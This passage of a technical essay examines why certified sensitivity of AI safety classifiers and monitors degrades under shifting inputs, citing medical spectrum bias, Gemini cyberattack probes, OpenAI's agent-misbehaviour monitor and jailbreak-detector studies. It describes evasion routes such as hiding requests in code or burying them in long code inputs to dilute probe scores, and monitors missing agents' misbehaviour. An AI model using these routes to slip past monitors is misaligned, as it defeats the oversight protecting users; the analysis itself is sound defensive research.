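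A new rule changes which inputs count towards sensitivity. The platform bans advertisements for vaping products from 1 July. In June, its classifier caught 960 of 1,000 dangerous posts, or 96 per cent. The ban adds 200 vaping advertisements to the dangerous posts, and the classifier flags four of them, in line with its 2 per cent false-alarm rate. Its sensitivity falls to 964 out of 1,200, or about 80 per cent (own arithmetic).

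If the evaluator reruns the June test in July, the result will still be 96 per cent, because the labels follow the old rule. The old test could even make the wrong classifier look better, because a version that had learned to flag vaping advertisements would show more false alarms on the June labels than the version that ignores them.

If a new rule bans vaping advertisements, relabelling the old sample may not be enough. An evaluator who kept only inputs that were dangerous under the old rule has no vaping advertisements in the sample. An evaluator who also stored a random sample of inputs that were harmless under the old rule can search it for newly banned content, though a rare type may still be missing.

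A narrower rule can also lower sensitivity. Suppose the platform lifts a ban on 300 of the original 1,000 posts, all of which the classifier had caught. It now catches 660 of the remaining 700, or 94.3 per cent, which is just below the minimum even though it still misses the same 40 posts (own arithmetic).

When the correct labels change, a system may have to answer far fewer requests to stay precise, even if the operator has newly labelled examples. In *Available Guardrails*, when 5 per cent of outcomes changed in this way, fresh labels restored precision to 0.913, but only by roughly halving the share of requests the system answered. At 10 per cent, the recalibrated system stopped answering requests.

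Sandoval and Topcu added a small component that estimates whether each decision conflicts with the deployer's policy and corrects those that probably do. In the best case, it caught 81 per cent of the unsafe content that the original classifier had missed. This suggests that a classifier may hold enough information to apply a new rule, even if its original output doesn't reflect that rule. But the corrected system makes different decisions, so the original classifier's certificate doesn't cover it.

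### When people adapt

People who want to get past the classifier move the weights towards its weakest kind. Suppose each sender makes one dangerous request a month, starting from the March mix. Every month, a tenth of the senders whose plain English or foreign-language requests the classifier blocked learn to hide their requests in code. Everyone else carries on as before. The results are as follows (own arithmetic):

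| Months | Share hidden in code | Overall sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 14% | 92.5% |
| 6 | 49% | 79.4% |
| 12 | 72% | 70.4% |

If this continues, few people with dangerous requests will still use plain English, where the classifier's sensitivity is 99 per cent. Overall sensitivity will fall towards 60 per cent, its sensitivity to requests hidden in code. Faster learning shortens the time this takes but doesn't change the end point.

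The model is pessimistic in some ways. Many people give up after a refusal, and some never find out which disguise works. The operator may also notice the disguised requests and improve the classifier. But the model leaves out new disguises, which could push sensitivity below 60 per cent.

Enforcement can change the mix in the same direction. Suppose the operator bans half of the people whose requests the classifier blocks, and the others continue as before. Of the original 1,000 monthly requests, 520 remain: 404 in plain English, 81 in other languages and 35 in code. The bans have reduced the harm, because the number of dangerous requests that get through has fallen from 40 to about 25. But sensitivity has also fallen, from 96.0 to 95.3 per cent (own arithmetic), so a regulator who looked only at sensitivity would wrongly conclude that the safeguard had become worse. Operators should therefore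 report the estimated number of misses alongside sensitivity.

### Why a larger sample does not help

An operator might hope to prevent these failures by testing on more data. The error in applying a March estimate to September traffic has two parts:

estimate − September sensitivity = (estimate − March sensitivity) + (March sensitivity − September sensitivity)

The first bracketed term is sampling error, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows. The second comes from the change in the mix and does not depend on n. The table shows the effect for the three-kind example, assuming the classifier misses exactly 4 per cent of each March sample (own arithmetic).

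| Dangerous inputs in the March sample | Misses | Sensitivity certified at 95% confidence | True sensitivity in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 80 | 95.2% | 85.9% |
| 20,000 | 800 | 95.8% | 85.9% |
| 200,000 | 8,000 | 95.9% | 85.9% |

With more data, the certified figure rises towards 96 per cent, further from the September figure. Spending a hundred times as much on labels only gives the evaluator a more precise estimate of the classifier's sensitivity in March.

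Raising the confidence level to 99.9 per cent lowers the certified sensitivity with 2,000 inputs to about 94.5 per cent, so the classifier fails and the operator avoids the September problem by luck. But this margin depends on the number of test inputs, not on how far the mix can move. With 200,000 inputs, the certified sensitivity at the same confidence level rises to about 95.9 per cent (own arithmetic).

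The strongest argument for a larger sample is that it gives better sensitivity estimates for each kind of input. In a sample of 2,000, only about 100 inputs are hidden in code, and catching 60 of them leaves a wide range of possible sensitivities. A sample of 20,000 contains about 1,000 such inputs, which makes the range much narrower. These estimates are useful if someone labels the kinds and later measures their new shares, and they are the starting point for guarantees that cover a stated range of mixes. That information is lost in a single pooled percentage. Even 200,000 inputs from March would contain no examples of an attack that did not exist then.

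### Spectrum bias in medicine

Doctors faced this problem with diagnostic tests long before content classifiers existed. A researcher who wants to evaluate a test quickly can compare hospital patients who have severe disease with healthy volunteers. The test will probably look excellent because the two groups are so different. In a clinic, the same test has to detect early or mild disease among people who are ill with something else.

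Ransohoff and Feinstein described the problem in 1978, in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (2008) summarises their observation: a test's sensitivity and false-alarm rate can differ between groups of patients, depending on the disease's severity, location and clinical features. This variation became known as spectrum bias. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, prefer "spectrum effect", because the variation would exist even in a perfectly run study.

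Jaeschke, Guyatt and Sackett, in *Users' Guides to the Medical Literature*, describe a test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein in the blood that researchers hoped would reveal bowel cancer. In an early study, CEA was raised in 35 of 36 people with advanced cancer of the colon or rectum, and much lower in healthy people. By the exact binomial formula, that result would certify a sensitivity above about 87 per cent at 95 per cent confidence (own arithmetic). When later studies included people with less advanced cancer and people with other gut diseases, the test's accuracy "plummeted", and doctors stopped using it for diagnosis and screening. The early result may well have been right for advanced cancer, but screening mostly looks for cancer at earlier stages.

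*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) found that the sensitivity of a rapid urine dipstick differed greatly between groups of patients at one American hospital's emergency department and walk-in clinic. The patients were 366 consecutive adults whose doctors had ordered a urine test to confirm or rule out an infection. Before seeing any results, the doctors recorded each patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Laboratory staff, who didn't know these estimates, then compared the dipstick with a bacterial culture. The dipstick detected 92 per cent of infections among the 107 patients whose estimated probability was above 50 per cent, but only 56 per cent among the other 259.

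By the weighted average of these two figures, the dipstick would detect about 88 per cent of infections in a clinic where 90 per cent of infected patients belong to the high-probability group, and about 67 per cent where only 30 per cent do (own arithmetic). This difference could arise even if both clinics used identical dipsticks and made no mistakes in using them.

Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) later showed the effect between countries in *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*. They studied infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in people with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. The same two experienced pathologists examined stomach tissue from both countries under a microscope, with a genetic test as the reference. The pathologists found 100 of 104 infections in the Portuguese patients (96.2 per cent), but only 63 of 95 in the Mozambican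 patients (66.3 per cent). An evaluator with only the Portuguese data could have certified a sensitivity above about 91 per cent (own arithmetic).

Lunet and colleagues suggest that the Mozambican infections were harder to see because the bacteria were sparser. Among the infections that both methods detected, 20.6 per cent were mild in Mozambique and 5.0 per cent in Portugal. This explanation is plausible, but the split between mild and denser infections can't account for the whole difference. Even if all four missed Portuguese infections were mild, the pathologists would have detected 5 of the 9 mild infections there, or about 56 per cent. If they detected the same share of mild infections in Mozambique, and every denser one, their overall sensitivity there would be about 86 per cent, well above the 66 per cent that the researchers found (own arithmetic).

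Perhaps many of the missed infections were even sparser than the mild ones the pathologists could see, or something else differed between the groups. Content classifiers have the same problem. "Requests in other languages" is too broad a kind if it contains both French and Wolof, because its sensitivity will change as the mix of languages within it changes. An operator who recalculates the average with new shares assumes that each s(k) has stayed the same, which is more likely for narrow kinds.

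Developers of content classifiers can easily repeat the mistake of the early CEA study. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that researchers who recruit sick and healthy people separately tend to choose cases that are more clear-cut than those seen in practice. A developer who compares blatant requests for bomb instructions with ordinary questions about cooking makes the same mistake. The classifier's sensitivity will look very high and its false-alarm rate very low until users send it a vague question about fertiliser or an essay on the history of explosives.

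### Whether sensitivity is a fixed property of a test

People often call sensitivity a fixed property of a test, unlike precision, which depends on prevalence. *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance* traces this idea to Ledley and Lusted, who thought that sensitivity depended on how a disease affects the body, regardless of the population the patients came from. The paper rejects the idea because most tests turn a continuous measurement into a yes or no, and because populations differ in features of the disease, such as severity, that affect the result.

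Usher-Smith and colleagues show by simulation how a continuous measurement produces the effect. Diabetes, for instance, means having a true fasting glucose level of at least 7.0 mmol/L, which a laboratory measures with some error. Among people with diabetes, those just above the threshold are the most likely to get a wrong result. If the whole population's glucose falls, fewer people have diabetes, but more of those who do are close to the threshold, so sensitivity falls together with prevalence. When 20 per cent of the simulated population had the disease, sensitivity was 85 per cent. In another simulation with the same prevalence, sick and healthy people formed two well-separated groups, and sensitivity was 98 per cent.

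Harmful content lies on a similar continuum. A rule against practical help with weapons has to draw a line between general chemistry and a complete recipe, and requests just over the line are the hardest to classify. If dangerous requests become rarer because people ask for less detail, the remaining ones may lie closer to the line, and sensitivity may fall.

The weighted average shows when the claim still holds. Sensitivity stays fixed, whatever happens to prevalence, if the mix of dangerous inputs and the sensitivity to each kind stay the same. It also stays fixed when the mix changes, provided the classifier catches every kind equally well. Real tests sometimes come close to these conditions. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which about one in three showed a statistically significant link between prevalence and either sensitivity or specificity (the share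 of healthy people who test negative). The other meta-analyses may have had too few studies to detect a link, but they do suggest that the effect is not always large.

According to *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, some medical researchers consider the accuracy of tests "unpredictable" because it may depend on too many factors, and others have proposed reporting the probability of disease after a given result instead. For a content classifier, the equivalent probability after a flag is precision, which varies with prevalence as well as with the mix. It is better to report sensitivity for each kind of harmful content, together with each kind's share of the test sample. An operator whose traffic contains six times as many requests hidden in code can then at least see that the published sensitivity of 96 per cent does not apply.

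## Measured losses of sensitivity in safety classifiers

Several research teams have measured how much a fixed classifier's error rates change when its inputs change. The largest loss of sensitivity came from making the inputs longer.

### Long inputs and Gemini's probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes classifiers that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Each is a probe that, like the one in Anthropic's system, reads a model's activations, here the numbers Gemini 2.5 Flash computes for every token (a word or part of a word). The team trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but set their thresholds using only short prompts. They then tested the probes at those thresholds on three sets of attacks. Short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. Multi-turn attacks began innocently and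 became malicious over several messages. For long attacks, the team inserted a harmful request before, after or among the code of several software projects. Harmless prompts built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Harmless multi-turn inputs flagged |
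|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Highest single tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Highest weighted average of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Weighted average, with long inputs in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

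The sensitivity of the simplest probe fell from 86 per cent on short attacks to less than 1 per cent on long ones. The long attacks contain different harmful requests from the short ones, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. But a probe trained on long inputs missed only 1.3 per cent of the requests in the long attacks, so they weren't unusually hard to recognise.

Averaging explains most of the loss. Suppose a harmful request takes up 100 tokens that score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a 200-token prompt, the average is 4.5 and the probe flags it. If an attacker adds the same request to 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is almost −1 and the probe misses it. An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, which helps but may not be enough. If each harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the request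 carries 99.9 per cent of the total weight in the short prompt but only 10 per cent in the long one, and the score falls from almost 10 to 0.1 (own arithmetic).

A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this dilution, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. If an ordinary token had a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm would be 0.1 per cent for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59 per cent for one of 900,000 tokens (own arithmetic). In measurements, one such probe flagged 44 per cent of harmless long inputs, and another version flagged 82 per cent.

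Kramár and colleagues selected a probe for further tests. It takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average, so one odd token is rarely enough to trigger it. This largely solved the problem with long inputs. The published percentages fit a test set of 231 long attacks, of which the probe missed seven. At 95 per cent confidence, that supports a sensitivity above about 94 per cent (own arithmetic), so the probe would narrowly fail to demonstrate a 95 per cent minimum even on this test. Adding long inputs to the training data worked about as well, but training then took 22 times the resources.

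With the new design, the selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks. The training data included such conversations, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps a window of ten tokens is too short to combine hints from several messages, although the activations for later tokens can carry some information about earlier ones. The probes that missed few multi-turn attacks also flagged at least 70 per cent of harmless conversations about security, so they were poor at telling the two apart. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, when instructed to classify the full text, missed 13.5 per cent of the attacks and flagged 19.7 per cent of the harmless conversations. The new designs also did little to stop attackers who adapt to the classifier.

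Language models that read the text can also lose sensitivity on long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 11 per cent of short attacks and 55 per cent of long ones.

These failures barely affected the team's summary score, which is an average of all the error rates, weighted so that a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The attention probe that missed 88 per cent of long attacks had a weighted error of 3.5 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent for the selected probe. A buyer who saw only those two figures might reasonably have chosen the first probe if it had been slightly cheaper.

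### Severe and borderline cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives figures from real incidents for a monitor that reads what OpenAI's coding agents do in internal use and rates any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Staff mainly review transcripts rated 3 or 4, so a serious incident rated 2 will probably go unseen.

OpenAI labelled 21 real transcripts as severity 3 and ran the monitor ten times on each. The monitor rated the transcript 3 or higher in 97.6 per cent of the runs. With the same monitor and threshold, the figure was 69 per cent on another 63 transcripts that OpenAI labelled as borderline severity 3. Across all 84 transcripts, sensitivity was about 76 per cent (own arithmetic). Whether this monitor would meet a 95 per cent minimum therefore depends heavily on whether the requirement covers borderline cases.

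The 97.6 per cent is also less certain than it looks, because the 210 runs behind it used only 21 transcripts, and running the monitor again on the same transcript doesn't add a new case. The monitor succeeded in 205 runs, which would be just enough to certify a sensitivity of 95 per cent if all 210 were independent cases. If it had caught all 21 transcripts in a single run, the lower limit on sensitivity at 95 per cent confidence would be about 87 per cent. With one miss, it would be about 79 per cent (own arithmetic).

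OpenAI also tested how the monitor might handle a kind of misbehaviour that its instructions did not describe. The instructions list known categories, so for each labelled example OpenAI removed the relevant category, or nearly all the detail about it, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95 per cent of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but rated fewer than half of them at 3. Staff who review only the top two levels would therefore miss most of these cases.

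This is a well-controlled test of a new kind, because the transcripts stay the same and only the instructions change. It may still overestimate the monitor's sensitivity, since the underlying language model could have learned about similar misbehaviour in training. OpenAI is developing further stages that pass on unusual cases rated 1 or 2, which could catch many of the missed cases but would require more review.

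The monitor did better on two existing test sets, OAI-repo-sabotage and BashArena, where it caught 100.0 and 99.1 per cent of cases. An evaluator using only those sets would not have expected the 69 per cent. The results on real transcripts may also be too high if an earlier monitor selected the transcripts. OpenAI doesn't rule this out in its account of the test.

Later figures don't show whether sensitivity has risen or fallen. OpenAI reports that the misuse safeguards for GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, had a recall of 94.8 per cent on difficult biology cases, compared with 80.6 per cent for cybersecurity. Checking both prompts and answers helped more in biology than in cybersecurity. In biology, recall was 87.7 per cent for prompts alone and 89.7 per cent for answers alone. These results can't be compared with the GPT-5 figures given earlier, which came from a different test set. OpenAI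 gives no number of cases or false-alarm rate next to the new results. It also warns that the severity levels for its coding agents in the GPT-5.6 card are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards, and it doesn't repeat the recall test in its account of the agents' misbehaviour.

### Certified limits when the groups differ

OpenAI's tests measure sensitivity, but not how often a formal certificate fails after a change. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, the source of the earlier example about AI-generated images, comes closer to measuring that. The researchers simulated six groups of cases with different score distributions and different shares of bad cases, from 5 to 45 per cent. A rule accepted cases with low scores and sent back the rest. Bad cases could make up at most 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the accepted cases, and the certificate allowed the rule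 to break this limit in 10 per cent of trials.

The researchers ran 100 trials of each setting with two types of certificate, one based on the exact binomial limit and one on sequential betting. When the calibration and test data contained all six groups, the rules broke their limits in at most 1 per cent of trials. When the researchers calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three, the rate rose to between 9 and 30 per cent. For example, with the exact binomial limit and a maximum of 10 per cent bad cases, it rose from 0 to 27 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 19 to 37 per cent). Random variation is unlikely to explain that increase.

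The study measured error among accepted cases, so its range of 9 to 30 per cent is not the chance that a sensitivity certificate fails. That error, like precision, depends on prevalence. Suppose a detector accepts all good cases and 5 per cent of bad ones, so its sensitivity is always 95 per cent. Bad cases make up 0.3 per cent of those it accepts if 5 per cent of all cases are bad, and 3.9 per cent if 45 per cent are bad (own arithmetic). Some of the broken limits in the simulation may therefore come from differences in prevalence, which would not affect sensitivity.

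The effect was also less consistent in real data. For the image detector, holding out whole image generators raised the failure rate from 0 to at most 6 per cent, still within the 10 per cent allowed. For detectors that identify machine faults from sound, with an error limit of 40 per cent, holding out whole types of machine raised the failure rate from 0–2 per cent to 18–26 per cent in three of four detectors. In one detector that the researchers examined closely, the error exceeded the limit in 63 per cent of the trials on valves and in none of the other trials.

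Calculating a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest one prevented most of the failures in the simulation. In the example above, the failure rate fell from 27 to 1 per cent, but the share of cases the rule accepted also fell, from 62 to 2 per cent. Few operators could work with a rule that sends back 98 per cent of their cases.

### When only the harmless inputs change

If the operator has promised to keep false alarms below a limit, a change in harmless inputs may force it to move the threshold. The same threshold applies to dangerous inputs, so moving it can change sensitivity.

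Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested jailbreak detectors on four open language models. They first set each detector's threshold to flag 5 per cent of Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. At those thresholds, most detectors flagged far more than 5 per cent of the harmless prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts. The team then reset the thresholds on a separate part of ToxicChat, which brought false alarms back to roughly 5 per cent or less. The table shows the results for a simple probe, tested on the same attacks from 12 published families before and after the reset.

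| Model | False alarms on ToxicChat, first threshold | Attacks detected, first threshold | Attacks detected after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

Restoring the limit on false alarms lowered the detection rate by 20 to 36 percentage points, although the probe and the attacks had not changed. Real users' prompts tend to score higher than curated ones, so the operator has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 5 per cent. The probe then misses every attack that scores between the old and new thresholds.

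Resetting the threshold can also raise detection. On Mistral, a detector called HiddenDetect flagged only 2.6 per cent of ToxicChat at its first threshold, so the operator could lower the threshold. Detection then rose from 3.7 to 9.4 per cent.

Detection of a single family of attacks can also change abruptly, which an average over 12 families does not show. One family adds a specially chosen string of characters to the request. On Llama-2, a detector called MTK caught 11.4 per cent of these attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4 per cent, and all of them at 7.6 per cent. The attacks' scores must lie very close together, so a small change in the threshold can lose or recover nearly the whole family. When false alarms were limited to 1 per cent, none of the detectors that read the models' internal signals caught more than 41.6 per cent of attacks on average.

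Giving the detector more examples of a missed attack can close such a gap, but it can also reduce detection of other attacks. MTK compares each prompt with a stored bank of 1,600 harmless and harmful examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones that resembled the missed family of attacks, then reset the threshold. On Llama-3, detection of that family rose from 0.2 to 100 per cent, while average detection of the other 11 fell from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent, which may well be a good trade. On Mistral, however, detection of the targeted family fell from 43.8 to 32.4 per cent, and the average for the others fell from 47.2 to 9.5 per cent. An evaluator therefore has to retest all the other families after an update meant to fix one.

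False alarms moved less in a study of email filters. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, calibrated three classifiers to flag at most 1 per cent of legitimate emails, using either messages from the company Enron or messages from a public collection called SpamAssassin. They then tested each classifier on both sources:

| Classifier | Tested on | False alarms, same source for calibration | False alarms, other source for calibration |
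|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | SpamAssassin | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | SpamAssassin | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Enron | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | SpamAssassin | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | Enron | 0.1% | 1.7% |

The SpamAssassin test had only 801 emails, so BERT's false alarms rose from about nine to about 17 (own arithmetic). Claude returned only 11 different scores, so both sources could easily have led to the same threshold, which may explain why its results didn't change.

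Bista and colleagues tested how much sensitivity a classifier can lose when its threshold is calibrated to respect the 1 per cent limit on false alarms, though they don't report sensitivity after a change of source. On a mixture of sources, an ordinary threshold for GPT-4o flagged 1.5 per cent of legitimate emails and caught 88.7 per cent of phishing and spam. The calibrated threshold flagged 0.1 per cent of legitimate emails but caught only 56.4 per cent of phishing and spam. GPT-4o had returned ten different scores, so there was no intermediate setting. For Claude, a similar correction lowered false alarms from 4.0 to 0.8 per cent and sensitivity from 93.8 to 87.5 per cent. BERT, whose scores took 1,176 values and separated the two classes well, lost only a tenth of a percentage point of sensitivity. Claude began with more false alarms than GPT-4o but lost less sensitivity, so an operator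 can't predict the loss from the size of the false-alarm problem.

### Constructed tests and real traffic

None of these studies tracked one classifier's sensitivity over time on a service's own traffic. Most of the dangerous inputs came from researchers or public collections, so the figures are limited evidence about deployment.

The Gemini results depend on long attacks that the researchers assembled themselves. If only 2 per cent of real attacks changed from short to that length, the simplest probe's overall sensitivity would fall by less than two percentage points (own arithmetic). But pasting a request into a lot of code takes almost no skill, so an attacker who knew of the weakness could get through nearly every time. The tests probably exaggerate the loss from accidental changes, since researchers choose changes they expect to be difficult. Attackers also choose such changes, so the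 worst results are a better guide to what determined people could achieve.

The rise in false alarms in the jailbreak study is convincing because the harmless prompts came from real users. The detection figures are harder to apply because they weight the 12 attack families equally, and real attackers are unlikely to use each family equally often. Detecting an attack also does not necessarily prevent harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues checked 40 model answers that an automatic judge had labeled harmful, only three gave help that someone could act on.

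OpenAI's 84 transcripts are the only dangerous cases here that came from ordinary use of a deployed system, and they record the behaviour of its own agents rather than requests from hostile users. Google's probes now run in public versions of Gemini, but the miss rates that Kramár and colleagues report come from test sets. To estimate either company's current sensitivity, an outsider would need the share of each kind of attack in its traffic and the classifier's sensitivity to each. Neither company's published results include both.

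Collecting such evidence looks feasible for the more common harms. OpenAI already takes random samples of ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it, generates new answers with an unreleased model and labels them automatically. For GPT-5.6, it predicted that 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would break its rules on harassment before any other safeguard acted. At that rate, a sample of a million answers would contain about 86 violations. If the safeguards caught every violation, 59 would be enough to certify a sensitivity of 95 per cent (own arithmetic). OpenAI cautions that its automatic labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, so people would have to check them. The method would be much harder to use for requests for help with biological weapons, which are presumably far rarer.

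## Guarantees that cover a declared set of changes

A certificate from one sample covers only the population that the sample was drawn from. An evaluator can extend the certificate by stating in advance which changes to that population it should cover, and proving that sensitivity stays above the minimum after any of them. Covering a wider set of changes requires more labelled examples, a better classifier or both.

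### Certifying every kind separately

Overall sensitivity is an average of the sensitivities to each kind of dangerous input, weighted by their shares, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. If m is the minimum and s(k) is at least m for every kind k, then for any shares w(k) that add up to 1:

s = Σ w(k) s(k) ≥ Σ w(k) m = m

An evaluator who certifies at least 95 per cent sensitivity on each kind of dangerous input has therefore certified it for every mix of those kinds, even if attackers send only the hardest kind for a month. Nobody has to predict the mix or measure it later. But a classifier now fails if its sensitivity is below 95 per cent on any one kind. The three-kind classifier from the earlier example, which catches 96 per cent of dangerous inputs in March, would fail because it catches only 60 per cent of the requests hidden in code.

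With 20 kinds, the Bonferroni correction requires each kind to pass at a significance level of 0.25 per cent instead of 5 per cent. If the classifier misses none, this takes 117 examples per kind, or 2,340 in all, compared with 59 for a certificate that covers a single mix (own arithmetic).

The correction is necessary if the evaluator certifies the kinds that pass and drops the others. If all 20 kinds were just below the minimum, uncorrected tests on 59 examples each would wrongly certify at least one of them about 63 per cent of the time. A single certificate that requires every kind to pass doesn't need the correction. It can be wrong only if a deficient kind passes its own test, which has at most a 5 per cent chance of happening. So 59 examples per kind are enough, or 1,180 in all (own arithmetic), but the operator gets no certificate if any kind fails.

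As with a single certificate, good classifiers often fail on the smallest sample. A classifier that catches 98 per cent of every kind has only about a 9 per cent chance of catching all 117 examples of one kind, and would almost never do so for all 20 kinds. To pass all 20 corrected tests about nine times in ten, it would need roughly 1,100 examples per kind, or 22,000 in all (own arithmetic). A single certificate needed 311 examples for the same chance.

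*Available Guardrails* gives a general method for working out this cost. It uses "availability" for the probability that a finite sample produces a certificate at all. If k* is the largest number of errors with which a sample of n examples still passes, and r is the true error rate, then

availability = Σ (i = 0 to k*) C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The paper's certificates cover precision on served cases (those the system is confident enough to answer), not sensitivity. The formula also works for sensitivity if n counts dangerous inputs and the errors are misses. However, the numbers below are for the paper's setting, with a minimum precision of 90 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of any wrong certificate.

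| Groups certified separately | True error rate | Served examples per group for an 80% chance of a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Adding groups raises the requirement slowly, roughly with the logarithm of their number. A thin margin between the true error rate and the 10 per cent limit raises it far more. With 50 groups and a true error rate of 9 per cent, the evaluator would need about 670,000 examples in all. Even 450 examples per group may be too few for a guarantee that covers every mix, because the 80 per cent chance applies to each group separately. If the results were independent, all 50 groups would pass together only about once in 70,000 attempts (own arithmetic).

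The paper also tested separate certification of groups on real data. For a system that moderates online comments, the share of traffic that the researchers could certify at 90 per cent precision fell from 97 to 85 per cent when they certified five groups separately instead of all comments together. For a language model that chooses software tools, the share fell from 17 to 9 per cent with four groups.

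An evaluator with too few examples may want to merge rare kinds into larger groups. In simulations where the researchers knew the true error rates, the best way of merging raised the certified share of traffic by about 16 percentage points on average, compared with merging into groups of equal traffic. When they had to estimate the error rates, choosing the merger with the best estimate gained only half a point, while choosing among candidate mergers on separate data gained 6 points. But merging is the wrong remedy if the guarantee should hold for every mix. The average within a merged group changes whenever its parts grow at different rates, so a change in the mix can still break the guarantee.

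The proof assumes that s(k) stays the same after deployment, so it has the same weakness for any kind in which some examples are easier to catch than others. In Google's tests of its Gemini probes, "requests for help with cyberattacks" would have been a bad choice of kind, because the simplest probe caught 86 per cent of short attacks and less than 1 per cent of long ones. Narrower kinds reduce the problem, but the number of kinds grows quickly. Ten topics, five languages and four formats make 200 kinds, and certifying each takes 162 examples with no misses, or 32,400 in all (own arithmetic). Attackers can still search within a kind for wordings that the classifier misses.

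A guarantee is easier to meet if operators declare limits on the mix instead of covering every possible one. In the three-kind example, if requests in code never exceed 5 per cent of the dangerous inputs and those in other languages never exceed 20 per cent, sensitivity stays above 95 per cent even on the worst permitted mix. Raising the limit for code to 8 per cent lowers the worst case to 94.5 per cent (own arithmetic, treating the three sensitivities as known exactly). The classifier can then pass even if it is weak on one kind of input, but someone has to check after deployment that the shares stay within the limits.

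### Reweighting the test sample

If the operator can find out how the new inputs differ from the old ones, the evaluator can make the old test sample resemble them by counting some examples more than others. The weight of an example x is the ratio of its probability among the new inputs to its probability among the old ones:

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

In the three-kind example, requests hidden in code grow from 5 to 30 per cent of dangerous inputs between March and September, so each such request in the March sample gets a weight of 6. Plain English requests get a weight of 0.625, and requests in other languages about 1.33. Among 1,000 dangerous inputs from March, the classifier caught 792 in plain English, 138 in other languages and 30 hidden in code. After weighting, these become 495, 184 and 180, which add up to 859, the correct figure for September (own arithmetic).

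The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change but the correct label for any given input doesn't. Under that assumption, the operator can estimate the weights from unlabelled traffic. The weights for dangerous inputs differ from those for all inputs only by a constant factor, the old prevalence divided by the new one, and this factor cancels in the calculations that follow.

Weighted conformal prediction turns the weights into a threshold. It extends conformal risk control, the rule for an average guarantee described earlier. For a new input x and a permitted miss rate α, the weighted rule chooses the highest threshold t for which

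[Σ w(xᵢ) over the test examples that score below t + w(x)] / [Σ w(xᵢ) over all n test examples + w(x)] ≤ α

If every weight is 1, this is the unweighted rule. Otherwise the method treats the new input as a possible miss and gives it its own weight, so an input unlike most of the test sample gets a lower threshold and the system is more likely to flag it. Like the unweighted rule, the method limits the miss rate only on average over samples. This limit also holds only if the weights are correct.

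The weights also require overlap, meaning that every type of new input must already occur in the old population. A type with an old probability of zero would need an infinite weight, and the sample would contain no examples of it. Rare types cause a milder form of the problem. A common measure of how much information remains after weighting is the effective sample size, (Σ w)² / Σ w². It is about 420 for the March sample, so the 1,000 examples give about as much information as 420 drawn from September's inputs. If only one of the 1,000 had been hidden in code, it would have needed a weight of 300, and the effective size would have been about 11 (own arithmetic).

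In practice, operators have to estimate the weights, and this can fail without any visible sign. Leong tested a version of the method on four safety classifiers: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, and two smaller models based on DeBERTa. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, learned to tell old inputs from new ones using each model's embeddings. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, here between 768 and 4,096 of them. If the regression gives an input a probability g of being new, the input's estimated weight is proportional to g / (1 − g).

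For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new examples perfectly. It gave all 300 old examples a near-zero probability of being new, so they all received the smallest weight Leong allowed, 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting, so the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which an operator could easily have mistaken for a perfect match between old and new inputs.

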